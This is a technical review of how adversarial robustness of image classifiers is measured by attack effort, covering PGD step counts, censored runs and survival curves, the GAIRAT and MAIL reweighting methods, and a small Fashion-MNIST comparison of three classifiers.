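# Measuring adversarial robustness by search effort, with iteration caps and relative distances

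## What is counted when an attack is a search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term. The researchers altered photographs by amounts a viewer could hardly see, and AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of them as ostriches. The definition has barely changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a small, well-crafted change to a natural input that produces a wrong output.

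Adversarial inputs are hard to find by chance. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The noise left the digits close to unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, in the right pattern, brought accuracy to zero. An attack is therefore a search for such a pattern, and some studies measure a model's robustness by counting the work that search takes.

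### The budget and the update

The search needs a limit on how much the input can change, or the attacker could swap in a different picture. In the common form of the rule, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a changed input x′ counts if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to eight levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The rule assumes that changes within the budget don't alter the true label, which is false when ε is large enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.5, half the full range, an attacker can turn any image solid grey.

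The attack that recurs most often is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it forward as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t iterations, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The function sgn keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, the step size. 𝒮 is the set of changes the budget allows. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to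 that limit. If α is 1/255, ε is 8/255 and the attack starts from the clean image, no pixel can reach the limit before the eighth step.

Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point inside the budget. They found that the loss rises and then levels off after a small number of iterations. When they ran the search from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that more of the same search would find little, though they acknowledge that there could still be an isolated point with much higher loss that gradients fail to reach.

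### Accuracy, distance and effort

Robust accuracy is the most widely reported result of such a search. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, defines it as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers report the share of inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack. This figure can only err upwards, and a badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

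*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the minimum adversarial distance, which requires no budget, as the length of the smallest change that alters the label. Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes. If a linear model decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the minimum distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, measured perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. For a deep network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point at each iteration, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label flips. The distance it finds is again an upper bound, because a nearer error may exist.

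Search effort, T, is the amount of searching a given attack does before it first succeeds. Counted in iterations, it is the steps-to-failure, the first iteration at which the model's answer is wrong. Robust accuracy and minimum distance have true values that depend on the model, the data and the chosen distance, and attacks only estimate them. T, however, is defined only for a particular attack. Halving the step size usually raises T even though the model is the same, and an attacker who already knew a perturbation that works would need only one step, whatever the model. Step counts can therefore be used to compare two models only if the attack and its settings are the same for both.

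### Reasons to count steps anyway

One reason to count steps is to save computation. An attack that moves a fixed amount per step and halts at the first error tends to need more steps when the boundary is further away, so the step count T can stand in for distance. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared PGD with early stopping against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to find very small perturbations. Under the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance), Carlini-Wagner tended to find the smallest perturbations, but it took about 40 times as long, and PGD found smaller ones on some images.

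T also indicates how much work an attacker must do. Mądry and colleagues compare their gradient-limited attacker to the adversary in modern cryptography, who can solve only problems that need a feasible amount of computation. On this view, a model that takes more work to break is safer in practice even if it breaks in the end. Carlini and colleagues object that few reasonable attackers could run 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. That objection seems right for an attacker who has the model's weights and pays only for computing time. It is weaker when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Such black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries (Carlini and colleagues do not consider more than 100,000 unusual), and the model's owner can limit how many anyone sends.

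Finally, T separates models that a pass-or-fail score ranks equal. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) give the example of two defences that both fall to zero accuracy, one after 100 iterations and the other after 10. They call the first more resistant. Their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, produced such a tie. An undefended network and a defence called DeepDefense both scored 0.0% at ε = 8/255 against the basic iterative method, which is nearly PGD without the random start. Their median distances to an error were 0.002 and 0.001. Distance therefore breaks the tie too, as Siedel and colleagues argue with a similar pair of hypothetical models, and it doesn't depend on a step size. The tie is a good argument against relying on robust accuracy alone, but a weaker one for choosing T.

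### Caps and unfinished runs

The evaluator sets an iteration cap C and records min(T, C), where T is the number of iterations the attack needs to succeed. An input that withstands all C iterations is therefore recorded as C. Statisticians call such a run right-censored, because it shows only that T is larger than C. The record also needs a flag for whether the attack succeeded, since an attack that succeeds exactly at step C would otherwise have the same entry as one that has not succeeded by then.

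An iteration cap affects the results for some models more than others. Siedel and colleagues found that 500 iterations were enough to break every image for two of their networks, but they had to raise the cap to 10,000 for a third, which was trained on adversarial examples. If they had kept the cap at 500, the results would have been least informative for this network, the most robust one, because some of its images would have remained unbroken.

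The natural summary is the survival curve, S(t) = P(T > t), the share of inputs still unbroken after t units of effort. If inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack count as T = 0, the curve starts at ordinary accuracy. It need not reach zero, because under a fixed perturbation budget some inputs may have no adversarial example, or none that this attack will ever find. T is infinite for those inputs, and the curve flattens out at the robust accuracy against that attack run to convergence. To check whether the curve has flattened, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the success rate goes up.

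*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated an ensemble defence with a reported accuracy of 48% and cut that to 26% by tripling the attack's step size. Accuracy was 20% at 50 iterations and 10% at 250, and further iterations changed nothing. As a survival curve, S(50) is 0.20 and S(250) is 0.10, followed by a plateau. The plateau held only for a single run of that attack. Repeating the attack three times per image lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different attack with 20 steps, started from images that PGD had already broken at a larger budget, lowered it to 5%.

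When every run shares the same cap, an evaluator can estimate S(t) by counting alone. Suppose an evaluator attacks ten inputs with C = 20, and four of them fail, at steps 2, 3, 3 and 7. Then S(2) = 0.9, S(3) = 0.7, and S(t) = 0.6 from step 7 to step 20. The median, the step by which half the inputs have failed, is unknown because fewer than half failed; it is above 20 or does not exist. The six inputs that did not fail are recorded as 20, so the average of the recorded values, 13.5, is only a lower bound on the mean effort.

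The general tool for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes as a common way to estimate a population's survival curve without assuming its shape. Its input is a list of pairs, each a time and a flag for whether the event occurred. It multiplies the survival rates of the successive failure times:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

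where d_i is the number of inputs that fail at step t_i and n_i the number still under attack just before it. In the example this gives 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7, and everything cancels except 6/10, the plain fraction. The cancellation happens whenever no run leaves the study before the cap except by failing.

A simple count of unbroken inputs is unreliable when runs stop at different points. Suppose an attack is run on four inputs. It breaks the first at step 5 and the third at step 15, while a crash ends the second run at step 10 and the evaluator stops the fourth at step 20. S(15), the fraction of inputs still unbroken after step 15, is 2/4 if the crashed run counts as unbroken and 1/3 if it is thrown out. The Kaplan-Meier estimator includes the crashed run until step 10 and gives 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. This estimate is sound only if the reason a run stopped had nothing to do with how close the attack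 was to succeeding. An evaluator who abandons attacks that look hopeless will bias the curve downwards.

Another option is to fit a formula. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to language models under attack and uses, among others, the Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k). The scale λ stretches the curve along the effort axis, and k determines whether the risk of failure rises (k above 1) or falls (k below 1) as the attack goes on. A fitted curve conveniently extends past the cap, but this is also dangerous because every Weibull curve eventually approaches zero and so cannot represent inputs that never break.

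### Iterations, queries and seconds

An iteration is one pass through an attack's own loop, and the number of queries it makes to the model varies between attacks. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the model's output, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Some attacks use one of each per iteration. Others add restarts or tune their own settings as they run, and use many more. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts queries instead of iterations, wrapping the model in a counter and stopping every attack at the same number of queries. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) also plots attack success against queries.

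An attack can evaluate the model many more times than its iteration count suggests. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) caps its attacks at 100 iterations and reports that many finish in fewer than ten. One of these attacks, SPSA, estimates the gradient from model outputs alone, with a batch size of 8,192, so 100 iterations require more than 800,000 evaluations of the model. The paper's iteration counts also don't equal the number of steps to the first misclassification, because the attacks stopped only when the wrong label led by a set margin.

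Running time also depends on the machine and the code. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that attacking one image on a CIFAR-10 network takes 1.1 seconds with DeepFool, more than 50 seconds with the older method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 0.18 seconds with a one-step attack. They measured these times on a 2015 laptop but used a graphics card for larger networks, so not all the times in their table are comparable.

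The choice among the three units hardly matters for one attack on one architecture, because the units rise roughly together, but it can reverse a ranking across attacks. It also determines whether runs share a cap. A limit of one hour per input gives all runs the same cap in seconds but stops them at different iteration counts, so a curve drawn over iterations would need Kaplan-Meier.

### Latent spaces and relative distances

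Distances are also hard to compare between models, particularly when they are measured in a latent space rather than in pixels. A latent space is the space of internal vectors from which a generative model makes an input, or in which a classifier represents one. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in a network's inner layers were as meaningful as single units, and concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, which is a reason to measure changes there. However, raw lengths grow with the number of coordinates. A change of 0.01 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.28 in a digit image with 784 pixels and 3.88 in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A relative distance corrects for size by dividing by a reference length. Szegedy and colleagues divide by the square root of the dimension, as do Dong and colleagues for networks with different image sizes, which gives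 0.01 for both changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the norm of the input, which gives an average distance to an error of 20% of the image's length for a small digit classifier and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. Neither method corrects for the quite different ways in which two models may use their coordinates.

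## Counting gradient steps to the decision boundary

In adversarial training, a developer attacks each training image using the current model's gradients and trains the model on the attacked copy. The standard version, from Mądry and colleagues, weights every copy equally. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that images close to the decision boundary should get more weight. Computing that distance exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they counted the PGD steps an image withstands before the model misclassifies it. They called the count κ and the method GAIRAT. Their count ranks images under a single model, whereas a 2026 comparison of three classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, uses step counts to rank models.

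Zhang and colleagues argue for unequal weights because a network's capacity is limited. Networks that easily fit all the clean images in CIFAR-10 could not get their error on attacked copies near zero within 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. As training continues, the model withstands the attack on more images, and these "guarded" images dominate training at the expense of the few that still break. Zhang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images gets worse as training continues, to this imbalance. They used the step count rather than the loss to find the fragile images, because a model that trains on worst-case copies learns to avoid large losses, which they considered to make the loss a poor guide.

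### Why a step count can measure distance

On a linear classifier with two classes, the step count really is a distance, up to rounding. Let f(x) = w·x + b, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the model is right. The loss falls as m grows, so its gradient points along −yw, and a sign step changes the image by −αy sgn(w). The new margin is

$$m' = y\,(w\cdot x + b) - \alpha\, w\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(w) = m - \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$$

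where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every step removes the same amount. If a margin of zero counts as an error, the first error comes at step

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{m}{\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1} \right\rceil$$

with the brackets meaning "round up".

A change to the image whose largest entry is r in absolute value lowers the margin by at most r‖w‖₁, and it reaches that maximum only if every pixel with nonzero weight moves by r in the direction that lowers the margin. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary therefore has size d = m/‖w‖₁, so T is d/α rounded up. DeepFool's formula for a linear model has the same form, with the ℓ2 norm of w in the denominator. If the count is T, d is greater than (T − 1)α and at most Tα.

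Suppose w = (3, −1, 2) and m = 0.12, so d = 0.02. With α = 0.007, the margin drops by 0.042 per step, to 0.078, then 0.036, then −0.006, so T is 3 and the distance must lie between 0.014 and 0.021. Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion to approximate an image's distance by κ × α.

### What breaks the equality

Having more than two classes is enough to break it. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label. Its gradient is

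$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

where z_j is the logit of class j, the raw score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Each wrong class pulls the image towards its own boundary in proportion to p_j, and the sign step follows the blend. That can be a slow route to the nearest boundary, even if all the boundaries are flat.

In a deep network the gradients also change from place to place, so steps lower the margin by unequal amounts, and a pixel may go up at one step and down at the next. No pixel can be more than Tα from its original value after T steps from the clean image, so an error at step T still proves that d is at most Tα. But the count no longer gives a lower limit on d, because the attack may have missed a nearer error. A high count can therefore mean a distant boundary or a poor search. *Understanding the geometry of deep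 learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives an example of a poor search, in which gradients became vanishingly small away from the training data and a one-step sign attack was much less effective for measuring the boundary.

The count T depends directly on the step size α. At d = 0.02, a step of 0.007 gives T = 3 and a step of 0.002 gives T = 10. Multiplying T by α corrects for this if the step size is fixed, but an attack that varies its step size has no single α.

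Projection distorts the step count most at GAIRAT's own settings, which are K = 10 steps, α = 0.007 and ε = 0.031. Starting from the clean image, four steps move a pixel by up to 0.028. A fifth would take it to 0.035, but projection cuts that back to 0.031. On the two-class linear model, every pixel that affects the classification is then at its limit, and further steps change nothing. An image that withstands five steps will therefore withstand any number, so counts of 6 to 9 could not occur.

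On a real network these later steps do occur, because gradient signs flip and pixels move from one limit to the other. The number of later steps measures how long the attack moved inside the budget or along its edge. An image that is misclassified at step 9 has an adversarial example within 0.031, but κ × α gives a distance of 0.063.

### The algorithm, line by line

PGD already has to run in order to make the training copies, so Zhang and colleagues put the count inside it at almost no extra cost. Their procedure runs as follows:

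1. Set the working image to the original, and set κ to 0.
2. If the model classifies the working image correctly, add 1 to κ.
3. Take one PGD step from the working image and project the result into the budget.
4. Go back to line 2 until K steps are complete.
5. Return the working image and κ.

The algorithm checks the model's answer before each step, so κ counts the correct answers on the clean image and the first nine attacked versions, and the tenth is never checked. A value of 0 means that the model got the clean image wrong. A value of 10 includes both images that the model first gets wrong after the tenth step and images that it never gets wrong, and no flag distinguishes them.

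The loop also doesn't stop at the first error. Suppose the model is right on the clean image and after steps 1 and 2, wrong after steps 3 and 4, and right again from step 5. The steps-to-failure is 3, but κ is 8. The model can become correct again even though PGD pushes the loss up, because the cross-entropy depends only on the correct label's probability. For example, that probability can fall from 0.30 to 0.25, which raises the loss, while the strongest rival's falls from 0.40 to 0.10, which makes the model's answer correct.

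In its strictest setting, a variant of the method stops at the first error, so κ equals the number of steps to failure, up to the cap. The variant builds on friendly adversarial training, which uses copies that only just cross the boundary. In the main experiment, however, the variant was already running at least three steps past the first error when the weights came into use.

The published listing starts from the clean image, while the paper's appendix reports a random start for its runs on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. This changes the count too. On a linear model with many pixels of similar weight, a uniformly random start barely moves the margin, because the random changes cancel out. It does put some pixels close to their limits, where projection soon stops them. The average fall in the margin after t steps is then

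$$\lVert w\rVert_1\left(t\alpha - \frac{(t\alpha)^2}{4\varepsilon}\right)$$

as long as tα is below 2ε. For an image at distance 0.030, the clean start takes 5 steps and the random start about 8. The guarantee that d is at most Tα lapses as well, because the search no longer begins at the original image.

### The weights and the reported gains

GAIRAT turns κ into a weight on the image's loss:

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

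It then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant λ shifts the curve, and a very large λ restores equal weights. Zhang and colleagues present the formula as a heuristic. With K = 10 and λ = 0, as in their main experiment, the weights before division are these:

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

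When PGD starts from the clean image, only counts from 0 to 4 give definite information about distance, and the weight hardly changes over that range. The weight drops sharply just after that, when the pixels have reached their limits. This suggests that GAIRAT weights images mostly by whether PGD breaks them within the budget and how late, and only slightly by distance. An image with κ = 10 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of an image the model already gets wrong, so it is effectively left out of training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a straight line and a curve half as steep, and the steepest of the three did best under PGD.

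The main experiment trained a large network, WRN-32-10, on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. All training examples had equal weight for the first 60 epochs because the decision boundary carries little information early in training. At the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, GAIRAT raised that accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. Under PGD+, which uses five random starts of 40 steps each, accuracy rose from 51.28% to 55.61%. These figures are medians of five runs.

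Moving from 20-step PGD to PGD+ lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for standard training and 2.2 for GAIRAT, and by 0.7 and 3.4 at the last checkpoint. GAIRAT's larger drop was a small warning. Still, accuracy levelled off when Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for up to 100 steps, which normally suggests that the search has found the adversarial examples that exist.

### Objections to the count

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), three of whom had also worked on GAIRAT, object in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that the step count κ is discrete and has only a few possible values. In the linear case with α = 0.007, each value covers a band of distances almost a quarter as wide as the whole budget.

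They also object to the count's maximum. In their histogram of the CIFAR-10 training images, the group at κ = 10 consists mostly of safe images but includes what appears to be a low proportion of critical ones. GAIRAT gives the whole group a weight near zero, so these critical images barely affect training. Below the maximum, they found little difference on their own measure between images at κ = 7 and images at κ = 9. This would be expected from projection, because with their settings of α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel that moves steadily from its original value reaches its limit at step 4.

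Their main objection is that the count depends on the path the attack takes. In their example, with one image and a limit of 50 iterations, PGD almost converged at step 14 and the loss stopped rising, so the count reached 50 and the image looked robust. A modified attack kept increasing the loss and got the same image misclassified at step 15 (the figure's caption gives 14).

This is a good example of a censored run mistaken for a measurement. It is less clean as evidence about paths, because the modified attack also took longer steps. The attack added 80% of the previous movement to each step as momentum, and at each of the first 15 iterations it searched for the best step size between 4/255 and 6/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign moves at least 4/255 at the first step and 7.2/255 at the second, for a total of at least 11.2/255, which already exceeds a budget of 8/255. Wang and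 colleagues accept that the modified attack would not give a better count, since it still follows gradients and its steps differ in length.

### Probabilistic margins

They replace κ with the probabilistic margin, the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{j\neq y} p_j$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1, is zero on the boundary between the two classes, and is negative when the model is wrong. One can compute it on the clean image or on the attacked copy, and they preferred the attacked copy after comparing results. They describe the measure as continuous and path-independent. It is continuous, but on the attacked copy it is path-independent only in a narrow sense. It ignores how the attack reached its end point, but that end point still comes from PGD, and a stalled attack will make the margin look too large.

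An image's weight is then the sigmoid of −γ(PM − β), where γ sets the steepness and β the midpoint. Wang and colleagues call the resulting method MAIL and combine it with two ways of training. MAIL-AT uses ordinary adversarial training. MAIL-TRADES uses TRADES, a loss that also rewards the model for giving similar predictions on the clean and attacked images. They tested each on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, against PGD, against an attack with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, and against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. Average robust accuracy over five runs, in per cent, was:

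| Training | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT gained six points under PGD but lost almost twelve under each of the other attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did worse than standard training even under PGD (25.74% against 28.69%).

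The new measure fixes most of this, but MAIL-AT still doesn't beat standard training under AutoAttack, although MAIL-TRADES does beat TRADES. The two versions of MAIL differ in how sharply they weight images. MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2, which gives the most fragile image about seven times the weight of the safest possible one. MAIL-AT uses γ = 10, which puts that ratio in the millions. MAIL-TRADES's better results may therefore come as much from its gentler weights as from the better measure. Wang and colleagues also compared κ and PM within each kind of training, and PM did better every time under AutoAttack. But they paired κ with GAIRAT's steep formula and PM with their own, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the measure from that of the weights either.

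### How GAIRAT's accuracy fell when the logits were scaled

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj and colleagues ran PGD with the model's logits multiplied by a positive constant. This scaling can't change the model's answers, because the largest logit stays the largest. However, the accuracy under attack of a GAIRAT model trained only on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues had reported higher accuracy for standard training at its last checkpoint, 46.73% under 20-step PGD and 46.08% under PGD+, but their attacks didn't use scaling.

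Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the reweighted loss biases the model towards certain samples and leaves it vulnerable to attacks that scale the logits. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT has obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this term in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* for a form of gradient masking in which a defence appears to defeat iterative attacks but fails against an attack designed to get around the masking.

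Scaling the logits can change the direction of an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its softmax probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, one rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival gets only 22% of the total weight on wrong classes, so PGD mostly pushes towards eight boundaries that are further away in score. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the rival's share rises to 99.7% and PGD pushes towards the class it can most easily reach. Training presumably does little to separate the logits of images that have almost no weight in the loss, which would make GAIRAT unusually prone to misdirecting PGD in this way.

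If so, the problem also affects κ. The attack that counts steps during training uses the same unscaled loss, so a badly aimed search produces a high count, which gives the image a tiny weight, and the model never trains properly on it. The probabilistic margin has a related weakness. In the example, scaling raises it from 0.04 to 0.76, although the boundary has not moved.

### Replies and later weighting schemes

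Zhang and colleagues report in their appendix that accuracy under a CW attack drops to around 40% for both GAIRAT and standard training. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. In their conclusion, they concede that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well, and argue that no one should expect a defence trained on one attack to do so. Wang and colleagues' figures support the 40% for GAIRAT but not for standard training, which kept 51.61% accuracy.

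Mismatch doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) both trained and tested GAIRAT on CW attacks and saw the same decrease. Their version of CW is the PGD loop with a different loss, the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it targets the strongest wrong class from the start, much as PGD does after scaling. They also set α to ε/10, so a pixel that starts at its original value can't reach its limit before step 10. GAIRAT still scored only 32.57% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, against 48.57% for standard training. Their random start complicates the comparison, but early projection is probably not the main cause.

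Zhang and colleagues' best reported result under AutoAttack is 59.64%, for GAIR-RST, a model trained on 500,000 extra images. In their code repository, they invite others to attack it. The result is weak evidence for weighting by κ, because the same table lists an earlier model, trained with the same extra images but without these weights, at 59.53% under a marginally larger budget. GAIR-RST also uses a different loss. When κ lowers the weight on an image's PGD copy, the loss shifts that weight to a CW copy of the same image, so no image drops out of training.

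Gao and colleagues think the real problem is that images with low weights effectively drop out of training. In their GAIRAT model, about four-fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2. They also ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability and found that the 10,000 most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so an image that is safe to ignore under one attack may be vulnerable to another.

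Their own method splits each image's weight among its clean, PGD and CW versions and keeps the total at 0.1 or more before normalisation. On ResNet-18 it scored 53.01% under PGD and 50.49% under CW, compared with 51.16% and 49.74% for standard training. Under AutoAttack, which they did not train on, the gain was 0.03 points, well within the variation between runs. The method avoids the harm GAIRAT does, but the results show little benefit from weighting.

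Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, find that GAIRAT and MAIL improve robustness to PGD but reduce robustness to stronger attacks. They replace the step count with the product of two quantities, how unsure the model is about the clean image and how far its predicted probabilities shift under attack. They add a constant to keep every weight above zero. They report consistent improvements over GAIRAT and MAIL across datasets and attacks. They also want robustness to be fairer between classes, and cite an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships. This gap suggests that weighting all images equally leaves some classes badly protected.

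*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) also emphasises fragile images, but does so through regularisation, a penalty added to the loss. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes other researchers who favour smaller perturbations or lower weights near the boundary, because a model that tries to memorise hard samples may learn a needlessly complicated boundary. The paper calls the question open. If these researchers are right, GAIRAT's weights would emphasise the wrong images even if κ measured distance perfectly.

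## Steps-to-failure of three classifiers under a cap of 20

Ranking models by step count is harder than ranking images within one model, because an attack may progress differently on each model. A small single-author study from 2026 ranked three classifiers this way. The researcher claims that steps-to-failure separates strong models from weak ones more clearly than the attack's loss curve or the steadiness of its gradients. The study's accuracy figures give little support for this claim for the two robust models, at least at the perturbation budget used for the plotted step counts.

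### Three models and two attacks

The images come from *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), a dataset of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, divided equally among ten categories. The researcher trained three versions of the same compact convolutional network, one on clean images and two with adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

To count steps to failure, the researcher took 3,000 test images that each model classified correctly and ran PGD on each image for 20 steps, starting from one random point inside the budget. The step size was a quarter of ε per pixel. The researcher numbered the steps from 0, so a failure "at step 0" is an error after the first update, or T = 1.

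Robust accuracy came from a separate test on all 10,000 test images. This attack also ran for 20 steps, but from three random starts, and an image counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
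| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

### Loss, gradients and steps at ε = 0.1

The average loss rose quickly for the ordinary model and slowly for the other two, reaching 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 68% and 64% for the correct label. The areas under these two loss curves differed by only 13.7%, but robust accuracy differed far more, at 8.35% against 68.24%. The researcher concludes that mean loss does not reliably indicate robustness.

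But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, while the accuracy gap comes from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one should expect roughly similar loss curves. The researcher also recorded attacks at ε = 0.2, but chose to plot those at 0.1 because it is a moderate budget and matches one model's training. A fair test of the loss would use the curves at 0.2.

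The gradients differed much more. The study measures how far they turn from one step to the next by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.208 and 0.300. The abstract calls the gradient patterns of the adversarially trained models quantitatively similar, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Gradient alignment distinguishes the two models quite well, but it doesn't rank models by robustness, since the ordinary model started at a moderate level and the most robust model had the lowest value.

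The ordinary model's step counts had a sharp spike at the first update. The researcher describes the distribution for the model trained at 0.1 as scattered, with some images failing early and others lasting many steps. The model trained at 0.2 had a spike at the last step, where the plot shows images that survived the whole attack. Of the three measures, the researcher thinks step counts separate the models most clearly.

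### Most images outlast the cap

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. At ε = 0.1, this share is 85% for the model trained at 0.1 and 89% for the model trained at 0.2. These shares come from the test with three starts. The step counts used only one start, which should leave at least as many images unbroken, so out of 3,000 images, at most about 455 should have failed for the first model and 326 for the second.

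Both models should therefore have their largest spike at the end, though the researcher mentions one only for the model trained at 0.2. Neither model's median step count was observed, because far fewer than half the images failed. If images that did not fail are counted as 20 steps, the average must be between 17.1 and 20 for the model trained at 0.1 and between 17.9 and 20 for the model trained at 0.2, so the ranges overlap almost completely.

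The four-point difference in survival is probably real, as its standard error with 3,000 images per model is about 0.9 points, but robust accuracy already shows it. Steps-to-failure can only add information about when the images that do not survive fail, and these are at most 15% of one sample and 11% of the other.

Some evidence suggests that the timing adds little. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defended models, starting from the clean image, with the same relative step size, ε/4, and a cap of 1,000 steps. Among images that failed, the median number of steps to failure was 2 or 3 for every defended model and 3 for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier.

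Two of their models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, differed in how many images failed but hardly at all in how quickly they failed. The models' robust accuracies were 42.70% and 67.52%, and their failing images took 3.88 and 3.84 steps on average. Small clothing pictures may behave differently, and the scattered distribution that the researcher describes suggests more variation in timing. Still, a histogram that puts survivors in the last bin can appear to show a difference in timing when the models differ mostly in robust accuracy.

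### The budget hides the large gap

The two robust models differ greatly only at ε = 0.2, and the study shows no step distribution for that budget. The accuracy table itself can place images roughly by distance. If every image broken at 0.1 is also breakable at 0.2, the correctly classified images divide as follows:

| Smallest budget that breaks the image | Model trained at 0.1 | Model trained at 0.2 |
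|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 15% | 11% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | 75% | 8% |
| Above 0.2, or none found | 10% | 81% |

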